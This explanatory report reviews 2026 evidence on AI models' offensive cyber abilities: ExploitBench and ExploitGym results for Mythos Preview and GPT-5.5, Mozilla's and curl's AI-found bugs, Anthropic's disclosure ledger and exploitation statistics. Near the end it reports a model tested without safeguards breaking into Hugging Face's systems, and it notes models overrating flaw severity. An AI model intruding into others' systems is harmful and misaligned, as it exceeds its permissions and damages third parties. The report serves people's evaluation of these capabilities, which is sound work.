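Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 differed most clearly in a test of building exploits. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) collected 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. For each flaw, they gave the models a description, the code change that had fixed it, V8's source code and the usual debugging tools. Each model had three tries per flaw, with 300 turns per try.

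Lee and Brumley divided an attack into 16 abilities on five levels and recorded how far each model got. At the first level, a model runs the flawed code, and at the second, it triggers the flaw. At the third, it uses the flaw to read or change chosen parts of memory. V8 keeps JavaScript's data in a closed-off region, its heap sandbox, so at the fourth level the model has to reach memory outside that region. At the fifth, it makes the program run the model's own code. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each level in at least one of its three tries.

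| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Got outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per try | $204 | $51 | $28 | $30 |

A benchmark that stopped at triggering the flaw, as CyberGym does, would have shown Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27. The gap was much larger on harder steps than triggering the flaw. GPT-5.5 did exploit one flaw to run its own code when it used Codex, OpenAI's command-line tool, in an attempt that cost $17.80.

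The grading makes these successes hard to fake. To get credit for running its own code, a model had to change the name of the program's main thread to a random string. JavaScript has no command for that, so the change proves that the model's code was running outside JavaScript. Each exploit also had to work in three rounds, with memory laid out differently each time. The models submitted 429 exploits with fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit that way.

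The difference in spending probably doesn't explain the gap. Mythos Preview's attempts cost four times as much as GPT-5.5's, so a comparison on equal budgets would give GPT-5.5 more attempts. But Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models' failures didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit, which suggests that the models were stuck rather than short of turns. With reminders to submit partial work and keep going, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but the reminders still produced no complete exploit. All of Mythos Preview's attempts cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind.

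Some of the models' knowledge may have come from published accounts of the same flaws. Changing the memory layout stops a model from copying an old exploit exactly, but the model could still remember how the exploit worked, and Lee and Brumley didn't claim to have ruled that out. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that some of the flaws had no public exploit. Lee, an experienced browser researcher, read Mythos Preview's transcripts and compared the model to a "fairly competent" specialist. In one case, the model got a technique to work that he and a colleague had rejected as too complicated.

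The test covered only part of what Mythos would need to do to hack Chrome. The model knew about each flaw and had the fix, so the test didn't measure whether it could find flaws. Chrome also runs V8 inside another sandbox, which an attacker would have to escape before taking over the computer. Lee and Brumley didn't test that step, or whether an exploit would still work on a slightly different version of the browser.

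The benchmark's design is independent of Anthropic, but its use is less so, because Lee and Brumley had access to Mythos Preview under an agreement with the company and published transcripts only for models that anyone can use. Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with people who look for flaws in their software. He wrote that he built the benchmark because people kept asking him whether to believe the articles that called Mythos the end of human security work or the ones that called it hype.

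*ExploitGym* (2026), a larger benchmark published in the same month, shows a much smaller gap. With a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of the benchmark's 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code, which would mean the two models exploited about 27% and 21% of those.

Differences in set-up could explain much of the disagreement between the two benchmarks. *ExploitGym*'s main results come from runs with standard defences switched off, while in Lee and Brumley's test GPT-5.5 usually failed at a defence, V8's sandbox. *ExploitGym* also reports that success rates fell substantially with the defences switched back on. A time limit also favours models that respond quickly, while a limit on turns doesn't. Mythos Preview's advantage therefore seems to have been greatest against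 well-protected software, where a new ability to build exploits would also matter most.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, using a method based on its general index of AI ability. In the general index, each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). Epoch AI fits these values to all the published scores, so it can compare two models even if nobody has run them on the same tests.

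The formula also shows why saturated tests hide differences between models. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability is three units above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 95%, and one five units above should score about 99%. A few badly written tasks would be enough to hide that difference. Mythos Preview was at or near the maximum on CyberGym and on Cybench, a set of 40 competition puzzles, so its lead on those tests could only be small.

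On the combined index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). In April it reached a level that the trend since early 2025 would have reached around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the index alone gives only a rough idea of how far apart the two models were.

Epoch AI called Mythos Preview "much better than GPT-5.5" at building exploits. It said that many of the first comparisons had used the early checkpoint or tests that were close to saturated, and that harder benchmarks, such as those from May, had since come out. Most of the scores public in early May supported the claim that the two models were about equal, and it was also accurate to cite the result of 18 exploits against none two weeks later.

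The index is less independent than it may look. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sources: *ExploitGym*, Lee and Brumley's benchmark, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. Anthropic developed SCONE-bench with its own Fellows Program and MATS, an outside research programme. It consists of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) that real attackers had exploited, and Anthropic itself reported that Mythos Preview could exploit all of them. Epoch AI also had to combine tests that allow one try with tests that allow 8 or 16. It couldn't include the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps. That omission may have reduced the lead shown in the index.

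The index mostly measures the ability to exploit flaws, so it can't settle the argument about finding them. Semgrep's *Mythos*, which criticises several popular opinions about the model, also describes building exploits as the model's biggest advance. But XBOW's testers thought Mythos Preview was substantially better than earlier models at finding likely flaws. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, ran it on more than fifty of its own code repositories and called it "a real step forward".

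These views are compatible if Mythos Preview was better mainly at showing which of its findings were real. A model that can build an exploit can test whether a suspected flaw is real, which leaves its users fewer false alarms to read. Epoch AI thought much of the practical gain came from this and from better judgement of severity, although XBOW had found that the model exaggerated the importance of its findings. Epoch AI couldn't say how many more flaws Mythos Preview would find than an older model for the same money. The closest it knew to a suitable benchmark was Anthropic's private crash test on open-source projects, which also gives credit for exploiting the flaws found.

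## What happened to the bugs: Firefox, curl and the public records

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after fixing 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. Benchmarks had not settled how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The fixes that followed are important evidence because maintainers have to work out whether a reported bug is real and whether it matters before they change any code.

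### Firefox's record month

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains where the 423 bugs came from. The three figures of 37 are approximate because Mozilla said only that the 111 bugs in those groups split roughly into thirds.

| Source of the bug | Fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
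| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the 423 bugs, or 73%. Schneier had called the model's launch a PR play, but in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) he described the 271 in the first announcement as "an extraordinary number".

Some of the credit belongs to the system Mozilla built around the model. Mozilla had tried auditing code with older models such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms. In February, Anthropic sent Mozilla flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, which led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. The scaffold points a model at one file, tells it that the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. The model can run the test, so it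 can discard a suspected bug that it can't trigger. Many copies of the model work on different files at once, and the rest of the pipeline removes duplicates and tracks each bug until a fix ships.

Fixes had already risen to 60 to 70 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6. Wiblin compared those months with 2025 and with April, and concluded that the pipeline and Mythos Preview both looked like large, separate causes of the increase. He subtracted about 37 bugs from the 271 because he thought other models had found them, but Mozilla counts those bugs separately, so his figure for Mythos Preview is about 70 too low.

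In April, the pipeline produced about eight times as many fixed bugs with Mythos Preview as with other models. This may exaggerate the model's advantage, because Mozilla doesn't say how many runs each model had or what they cost. A bug that either model could have found is also credited to whichever found it first. But Opus 4.6 had searched the code before Mythos Preview and may have already found some of the easier bugs. A fair comparison would give both models the same files and the same budget.

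Fuzzing, other older methods and outside reporters together accounted for about 78 fixes in April, more than three times the 2025 average monthly total of 21.5 given in Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Part of the rise therefore came from outside Mozilla's pipeline, though the outside reporters may well have used AI too. Mozilla also put far more work into fixing bugs than usual, and over 100 people contributed code.

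Some of the bugs were old, including one from 15 years ago and another from 20. A first thorough search finds flaws that have accumulated over decades, so April's total is a poor guide to how many a model would find in a normal month.

One of the bugs Mozilla made public involves tables on web pages. A cell set to rowspan=0 extends down through all the remaining rows. Firefox stored a number for the table's layout in a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything above 65,535. Firefox normally capped the number to fit, but a very short test page got around the cap by adding more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years.

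Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A "high" rating means that normal browsing can trigger the bug. Mozilla usually judges this from the kind of crash, without building an exploit, and an attacker would normally need several such bugs to get through Firefox's layers of defence. Security Boulevard therefore overstated the danger when it described the high-severity bugs as ones that attackers could exploit if a user simply visited a malicious page.

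The models also failed at some attacks. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Mozilla had responded by freezing those prototypes in the browser's most privileged process. Mozilla's logs recorded the models trying this attack many times without success.

### Stenberg's changing view of AI reports

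Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had been judging AI-written bug reports long before he saw one from Mythos Preview. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that curl was getting three or four security reports a week in September 2025. Most didn't describe a real security problem, but his team of seven still had to assess each one, which could take days.

The worst reports were fabricated. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe one in which the faulty function didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the debugger output was made up. He had complained publicly about such reports in a July 2025 post that Anthropic later cited as a sign of how bad AI reports used to be. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports and left HackerOne, the site that had handled them. It has since returned to HackerOne, but its disclosure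 policy still offers no rewards.

By autumn 2025, Stenberg was still getting reports of invented flaws from people using chatbots, but companies with specialised AI tools were finding real bugs. The curl project had begun using scanners from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, which by the following May had led to hundreds of bug fixes, probably a dozen or more of them for CVEs.

In May 2026, the Mythos Preview scan produced one low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg called the model's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" and saw no evidence that the model found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools had. He was much more positive about AI in general. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, he wrote that AI tools were significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser, and that projects that hadn't used them would probably find a huge number. The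 scan had also turned up about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that experts disagreed about what the result meant, and that some attributed it to curl's strong security. Curl's developers had run fuzzers and code analysers for years and had rewritten each line more than four times on average. Curl is also a narrower target than a browser. It has 176,000 lines of code and mainly transfers data, while Firefox has to run programs written by strangers. Mythos could therefore find few vulnerabilities in curl and still find many in Firefox.

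Epoch AI suggested that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. That may be true, but curl still contained plenty of flaws. Stenberg's post set off a wave of research, according to AISLE (2026), and curl later published 18 CVEs with a single release, a record at the time. AISLE had found six of them, including the oldest security flaw ever reported in curl. Given its age, that flaw was almost certainly in the code that Mythos Preview had scanned.

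In October, curl published another 24 CVEs with its next big batch of fixes (Stenberg's weekly note, 16 October 2026). One was the first that curl had rated high severity since 2023, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The program was using memory it had already released. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The May scan had reported no memory flaws, so if this one was already in the code, the scan missed it.

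The scan may have understated the model's ability. Stenberg had signed a contract for access to the model, but after weeks of delay he accepted an offer for someone else to run it and send him the results. In that scan, copies of the model read files in parallel and the main session checked each suspected flaw against the source code, whereas Mozilla's pipeline had the model write and run tests. One scan of curl can't show what Mythos Preview would have found with a better scaffold and repeated attempts, though access to the model alone wasn't enough to beat the tools curl already had.

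### "Just bugs"

By autumn, Stenberg was no longer complaining about worthless reports. He wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that they had practically disappeared since the spring, and that the new reports were usually accurate and came with good tests. People had used AI in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months. He added that AI, like people, was still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability.

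The number of accurate reports had become a problem. From 26 October, curl asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public so that others could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) described the key maintainers as overloaded and called the change part of a "survival strategy".

Around the same time, curl signed up for OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that ask for it. On 5 November, Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low. The results are in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

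| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and applying its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses, so the result isn't a second test of Mythos Preview.

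The same 45 reports have a success rate of 91% if every real bug counts, or 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Of these reports, 80% described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, compared with about 43% of all the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Curl had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability, which may explain part of the difference.

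Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later. Few would have affected users, because AI tends to find problems that no user has run into. Stenberg was grateful for the reports but wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

### Counts across many organisations

Epoch AI looked beyond Firefox and curl, counting published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to grow because a flaw can take a while to enter the public record.

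The timing fits the launch of Glasswing, but spending also surged through Glasswing's credits and OpenAI's Daybreak programme, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Firefox offers some support for this explanation, because Mozilla's fixes rose to about three times the 2025 level in February and March, before its big batch of Mythos Preview fixes. That increase falls between Epoch AI's figures for April and May, though Mozilla counts bugs of all severities.

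Glasswing partners reported increases too. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included over five times as many patches as usual. Palo Alto Networks had used OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview, so the contribution of each can't be measured from the number of patches.

VulnCheck counted only flaws that it could trace to Anthropic. In April, its researcher Patrick Garrity found 40 CVE records that might involve Anthropic's staff but could tie only one, the FreeBSD flaw, directly to Glasswing, according to daily.dev's summary of an article in *The Register*. By 9 November, his total was 442, or about 63 a month.

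Garrity used these totals to question whether Glasswing had lived up to its publicity. The totals are a reasonable check on what Anthropic itself has disclosed, but CVE counts can miss many bugs. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, so three CVEs cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150. It credited only three other CVEs in that account directly to Anthropic. A count of CVEs credited to Anthropic could therefore miss nearly all of the Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview found.

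### Anthropic's own records

In May, Anthropic published its dashboard and a ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Both cover only open-source software. VulnCheck called the ledger "a meaningful first step" in June, but Garrity became more critical as the backlog grew. The May figure for fixes below comes from a post on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), and the September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

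| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Flaws fixed, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Entries marked "fixed" in the ledger | not given | 202 | 217 |
| Share of reviewed flaws that outside firms confirmed | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |

In November, VulnCheck emphasised that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws in two months but only 15 fixes. The dashboard's broader count of fixes rose by 208 over the same period, but maintainers had still fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covered the criticism, including VulnCheck's count of 217 entries marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. These total 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard.

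A low number of fixes doesn't mean the other flaws are false. Many reports were only weeks old, and maintainers have to find time to deal with them. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws.

VulnCheck's other main criticism was partly a misunderstanding. It pointed to a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,650, as proof that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. If someone else has already reported a flaw, Anthropic marks its entry as withdrawn. There were only 419 withdrawn entries in November, including some withdrawn for other reasons. Garrity had better evidence in September, when he found 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic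 reported them.

The duplicates are still a legitimate complaint, because Anthropic had sent many of them to maintainers. Some maintainers therefore spent time on reports of bugs that Anthropic had already told them about. Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws in November after discovering that it had sent duplicates.

The 94.2% also covers only part of what maintainers received. By November, Anthropic had sent them 1,862 flaws that outside firms had checked and 3,225 that nobody outside the company had checked first. Some projects had asked for unchecked reports, as curl did when it joined OSS Scanner. More than 4,000 confirmed flaws hadn't yet reached a maintainer through the checked route, which Anthropic blamed on a shortage of people to review findings and write reports. Sending unchecked reports gets around that shortage but leaves more of the sorting to maintainers.

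### Who decides how serious a flaw is

At launch, outside reviewers had given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. By November, with 1,868 flaws reviewed, the rate was almost the same at 88%, and 97.9% of the ratings were within one level of each other.

The firms agreed with the model less often about the most severe category. The model had rated 302 of these flaws critical, and the firms agreed on 170 of them, or 56%. They moved most of the others down one level, to high. They also raised 19 flaws to critical that the model had rated lower, which brought their total to 189. The combined totals for critical and high were almost the same, at 1,430 for the model and 1,411 for the firms.

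Anthropic's original claim of "thousands" of serious flaws now looks plausible by the firms' ratings. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws in all, so the claim would hold even if the rest were much milder on average than these 1,868. The rest are probably milder, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first.

Among flaws that both the model and maintainers had rated by September, the model rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% critical or high, according to Garrity. Anthropic attributes the difference to rules that each project applies to its own code and that the model doesn't have access to. Maintainers usually know better than anyone whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, though some may be inclined to play down mistakes in their own work. If the maintainers are right, nearly half of the flaws in this group that the model rated critical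 or high were less serious.

Cornelißen, whose project uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software, advises maintainers to recalculate the severity of every report and ask for a working demonstration. His project had reported 120 flaws, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. He attributes that rate to checking each finding before sending it, which also limits how many the project can send.

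### What the published hashes prove

Anthropic can't describe an unfixed flaw in public without helping attackers, so the ledger starts with a hash. Anthropic records a finding in a fixed-format document that includes the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the file that demonstrates it. It then runs the document through SHA-3-512, a standard function that turns any text into a 512-bit number, and publishes the number.

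Nobody can realistically work out the flaw from the hash. When the period for keeping the flaw private ends, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can check it against the hash.

A match shows only that Anthropic hasn't changed its account of the flaw, not that the flaw is real or that the date in the ledger is right. That date comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Outsiders can be sure only that the document existed by the time the hash appeared in public, and Anthropic has updated the ledger in infrequent batches.

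Anthropic could also avoid embarrassment by withdrawing a bad finding before it has to publish the details. It has promised never to remove a hash, so outsiders can count the withdrawn entries, but they can't read any that were withdrawn before publication. Some withdrawals are harmless, such as when Anthropic edits a document and the new version needs a new hash, so the old entry counts as withdrawn.

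In November, the ledger had 7,349 entries. For most of them, the public could see little more than a hash, a status and some severity ratings, although VulnCheck described the findings as "made public". The other 30,000 or so suspected flaws had no entry, so Anthropic had made no commitment about them that outsiders could check.

The dashboard gives no total for the findings Anthropic has opened, but by early November it linked roughly a hundred, a little over 1% of the ledger, to published CVE records or GitHub security advisories. These include a flaw in wolfSSL that let an attacker forge a certificate for any website, and one in the messaging program Rocket.Chat that let an outsider become an administrator. Nobody appears to have published a count of the hashes outsiders have recomputed. For the opened flaws, the advisories and the maintainers' fixes are better evidence than a matching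 hash because they show that someone responsible for the software took the flaw seriously.

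## Whether the expected attacks came

In the spring, some people expected a "vulnpocalypse", which *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) describes as a flood of newly discovered flaws that attackers exploit on a large scale. By November, maintainers had still not fixed most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, so attackers had plenty to exploit if they could find the same ones.

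Few of the predictions included a date or a number. Anthropic's warning of severe effects had neither, and Friedman predicted attacks on major infrastructure only if the model became widely available. Lindner gave a date, about September or October, but it was for the arrival of an equivalent Chinese model, not for attacks.

The security-training company KnowBe4 made more specific predictions. By early May, it had published *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster*, whose title contains three that outsiders could check.

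Ten days after the launch, Elze (2026) made a calmer forecast in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*. Elze, who works for the security consultancy TrustedSec, called Mythos "legitimately impressive" and thought it would shorten the time between the publication of a flaw and the first attacks on it, which would make slow patching more dangerous. But he expected most break-ins to keep relying on stolen passwords, phishing, known flaws and poorly segmented networks.

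### What practitioners told Reuters in May

Six weeks after the launch, Reuters reported that many security professionals thought the fears were overstated (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Officials in several countries had met banks to discuss the risk, and the White House was considering rules for the release of new models. Isaac Evans, who runs Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects.

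A researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The researcher agreed that Mythos was better, since it found more bugs with a weaker prompt, but thought the hard part was checking the flaws, ranking them, and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at the security firm Halcyon, said most threats still didn't involve AI.

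These people knew how attacks usually happen, which is useful for judging the next few months, but they had no special knowledge of how quickly attackers would adopt new tools. The same article mentions that on 11 May Google announced the first known case of a major crime group using AI to find an unknown flaw, which the group had planned to exploit on a mass scale.

### More flaws, and a smaller share exploited

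Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the CVE list had passed 100,000 new entries for the year by 18 November. VulnCheck's figures imply roughly 47,000 for all of 2025. KnowBe4 was therefore right about the number of flaws. The forecast from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, was too low, even after FIRST raised it to about 66,000 at mid-year.

Some of the increase came from record-keeping. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, FIRST attributed the surge partly to AI and partly to two organisations filing far more records. GitHub's security advisories had risen by 449% in a year, and VulnCheck's filings had risen by 3,119% as it worked through a backlog of flaws that nobody had numbered.

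VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. In the table, its figures for 2026 come from Garrity's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), and its earlier figures come from Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation*. The approximate numbers of new CVEs are calculated from shares and growth rates that VulnCheck published, including some in *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026).

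| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws with first evidence of exploitation | 432 | 452 | 495 |
| New CVEs, approximate | 22,700 | 24,400 | 35,400 |
| Exploited flaws as a share of new CVEs | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The share of flaws that attackers exploit, which people often cite as reassurance because it is low, can stay the same while the number of exploited flaws grows. At 1.4%, 50,000 new flaws would mean 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 would mean 1,400, giving defenders twice as many dangerous flaws to fix.

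So far the increase has been smaller than that, because the share of new CVEs that attackers exploit fell. Attackers started exploiting about 15% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while the number of new CVEs rose by more than half. If the share stays at 1.4% for all of 2026, the year's total will be at least 1,400 exploited flaws, up from 884 in 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that draws on several lists of exploited flaws, had 674 for the first eight months, a rate of about 1,000 a year, which would be a smaller rise.

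The scoreboard omits the ratio of exploited flaws to new CVEs for two reasons. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count of new flaws without affecting the count of exploited ones. Attackers also often start exploiting a flaw months or years after its publication, so the flaws exploited in a given year are often not the ones published that year. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication is a better measure. Garrity counted roughly 200 of these in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in the first half of 2025 and 196 in the first half of 2024, so early attacks hardly increased.

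FIRST's researchers reached a similar conclusion. They distinguished new flaws in general from the few that attackers use or are likely to use soon. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that the number needing urgent fixes stayed flat.

All of this is weak evidence about the autumn, because VulnCheck's exploitation figures end in June, less than three months after the Mythos announcement. Zero Day Clock had counted 57,883 new CVEs by the end of August, and VulnCheck had counted 93,450 by 9 November. If those counts are comparable, new CVEs were appearing about twice as fast after August as before. Garrity wrote in July that it was too early to tell whether exploitation would eventually catch up.

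Garrity also checked whether attackers preferred flaws that AI had found. They had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, almost the same as the overall share. In November, they had exploited 2 of Anthropic's 442 AI-found flaws, compared with about six expected at the overall rate, though many of the 442 were recent. These figures exclude flaws that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves.

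### How soon attacks begin

Elze's prediction of faster attacks has held up fairly well. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

Attacks on zero-days didn't become more common. In 2025, 29% of the exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published, or about 128 every six months. In the first half of 2026, the share was 23%, or about 116 flaws. If attackers were using AI to find large numbers of unknown flaws, this number should have risen most. The count could miss attacks that nobody has noticed yet, but it doesn't support KnowBe4's prediction that most of the year's flaws would be zero-days.

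Other firms report much shorter delays. Alexander Leslie, an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future, said the average time attackers took to exploit a vulnerability had fallen from 72 hours to 24, according to Carrier Management (2026). That average and VulnCheck's median of 80 days can't describe the same set of flaws. VulnCheck includes flaws that attackers ignored for months or years, so Leslie was probably describing only flaws they attacked quickly.

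CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers exploited 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). These figures show that attackers are fast, but not how much of their speed comes from AI.

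Defenders can have as little as a day between the publication of a flaw and the first attacks. On 8 November, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software that doctors use for patients' records. It also put vulnerable copies online in seven countries as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the next day, and that over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from just 12 internet addresses. Attackers stole database passwords and installed back doors. None of the eight flaws they used appeared on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, so anyone relying on that list would have missed all of them.

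Serious attacks also happened after public warnings. In October, hackers manipulated industrial controls at hundreds of French supermarkets. *Dangerous flaws in refrigeration equipment were disclosed months before retail attacks* (Jones, 2026) reported that flaws in the equipment had been public for months. If the hackers used those flaws, they didn't need an AI model to find them.

### A break-in that was a test

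Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, relayed the most alarming report about Mythos, that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems". That would have been a catastrophe if an outsider had done it, and startling even as a test.

*Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the more dramatic version with a much narrower account that a US official gave the Associated Press. In the official's account, intelligence agencies had run Mythos on their own classified systems to look for weaknesses, and it had found some within hours. The official did not say that the model had exploited them, and nobody claimed that an outsider had got in. It was unclear whether anyone could exploit the flaws immediately, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US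 gov systems* (2026).

Warner said "broke into", which means using a flaw to get inside, but the official described only finding flaws. Warner also left out the word "test", so a reader could easily picture an attack from outside. Agencies testing their own systems can give a model access that a foreign spy would first have to gain.

The correction is also uncertain, because it comes from one unnamed official who may have wanted to play down an embarrassing result, and Warner's position gives him access to secret briefings. Outsiders can't check either account. Both support the claim that Mythos could find flaws quickly in sensitive systems, but neither is evidence of an attack.

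### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, computer failures disrupted Microsoft's email, US air travel, JPMorgan Chase's payments, Apple's online services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Conspiracy theories spread on social media, and the failures drew attention to AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies knew of no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

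Most of the explanations were ordinary. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI agents were not responsible. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's own network stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. These are the organisations' own accounts, and several gave few details, but nobody has produced evidence for a different cause.

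The NSA's failure did have an indirect link to AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said some systems had not come back up properly after staff installed urgent fixes for PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. AI had helped find the PHP flaws. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. If Clayton was right, the disruption came from fixing flaws that AI had helped find, which is close to what the researcher with early access to Mythos had worried about in May.

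A real cyberattack also breached an unclassified CIA system for analysing publicly available information that month. It was unclear who was responsible, so the breach is not evidence for or against the predictions about AI.

### Why no catastrophe was visible

Opinion had already shifted in July, when a model that OpenAI was testing without its usual safeguards broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. People had directed the GTG-1002 campaign, so doubters could argue that AI was only speeding up human hackers. That was much harder to argue after the July intrusion, and the debate moved towards how often such attacks would happen and who could launch them.

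The intrusion OpenAI disclosed didn't persuade everyone that a wave of attacks had begun. A week after the disclosure, Garrity concluded that AI hacking abilities had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", though he added that the risk wasn't imaginary. One incident can show that an attack is possible, but Garrity was counting how often attackers exploited flaws. By that measure the feared wave had not appeared, and there are four main explanations: exaggerated claims about AI's abilities, safeguards, restricted access to the models, and attackers' slowness to use them.

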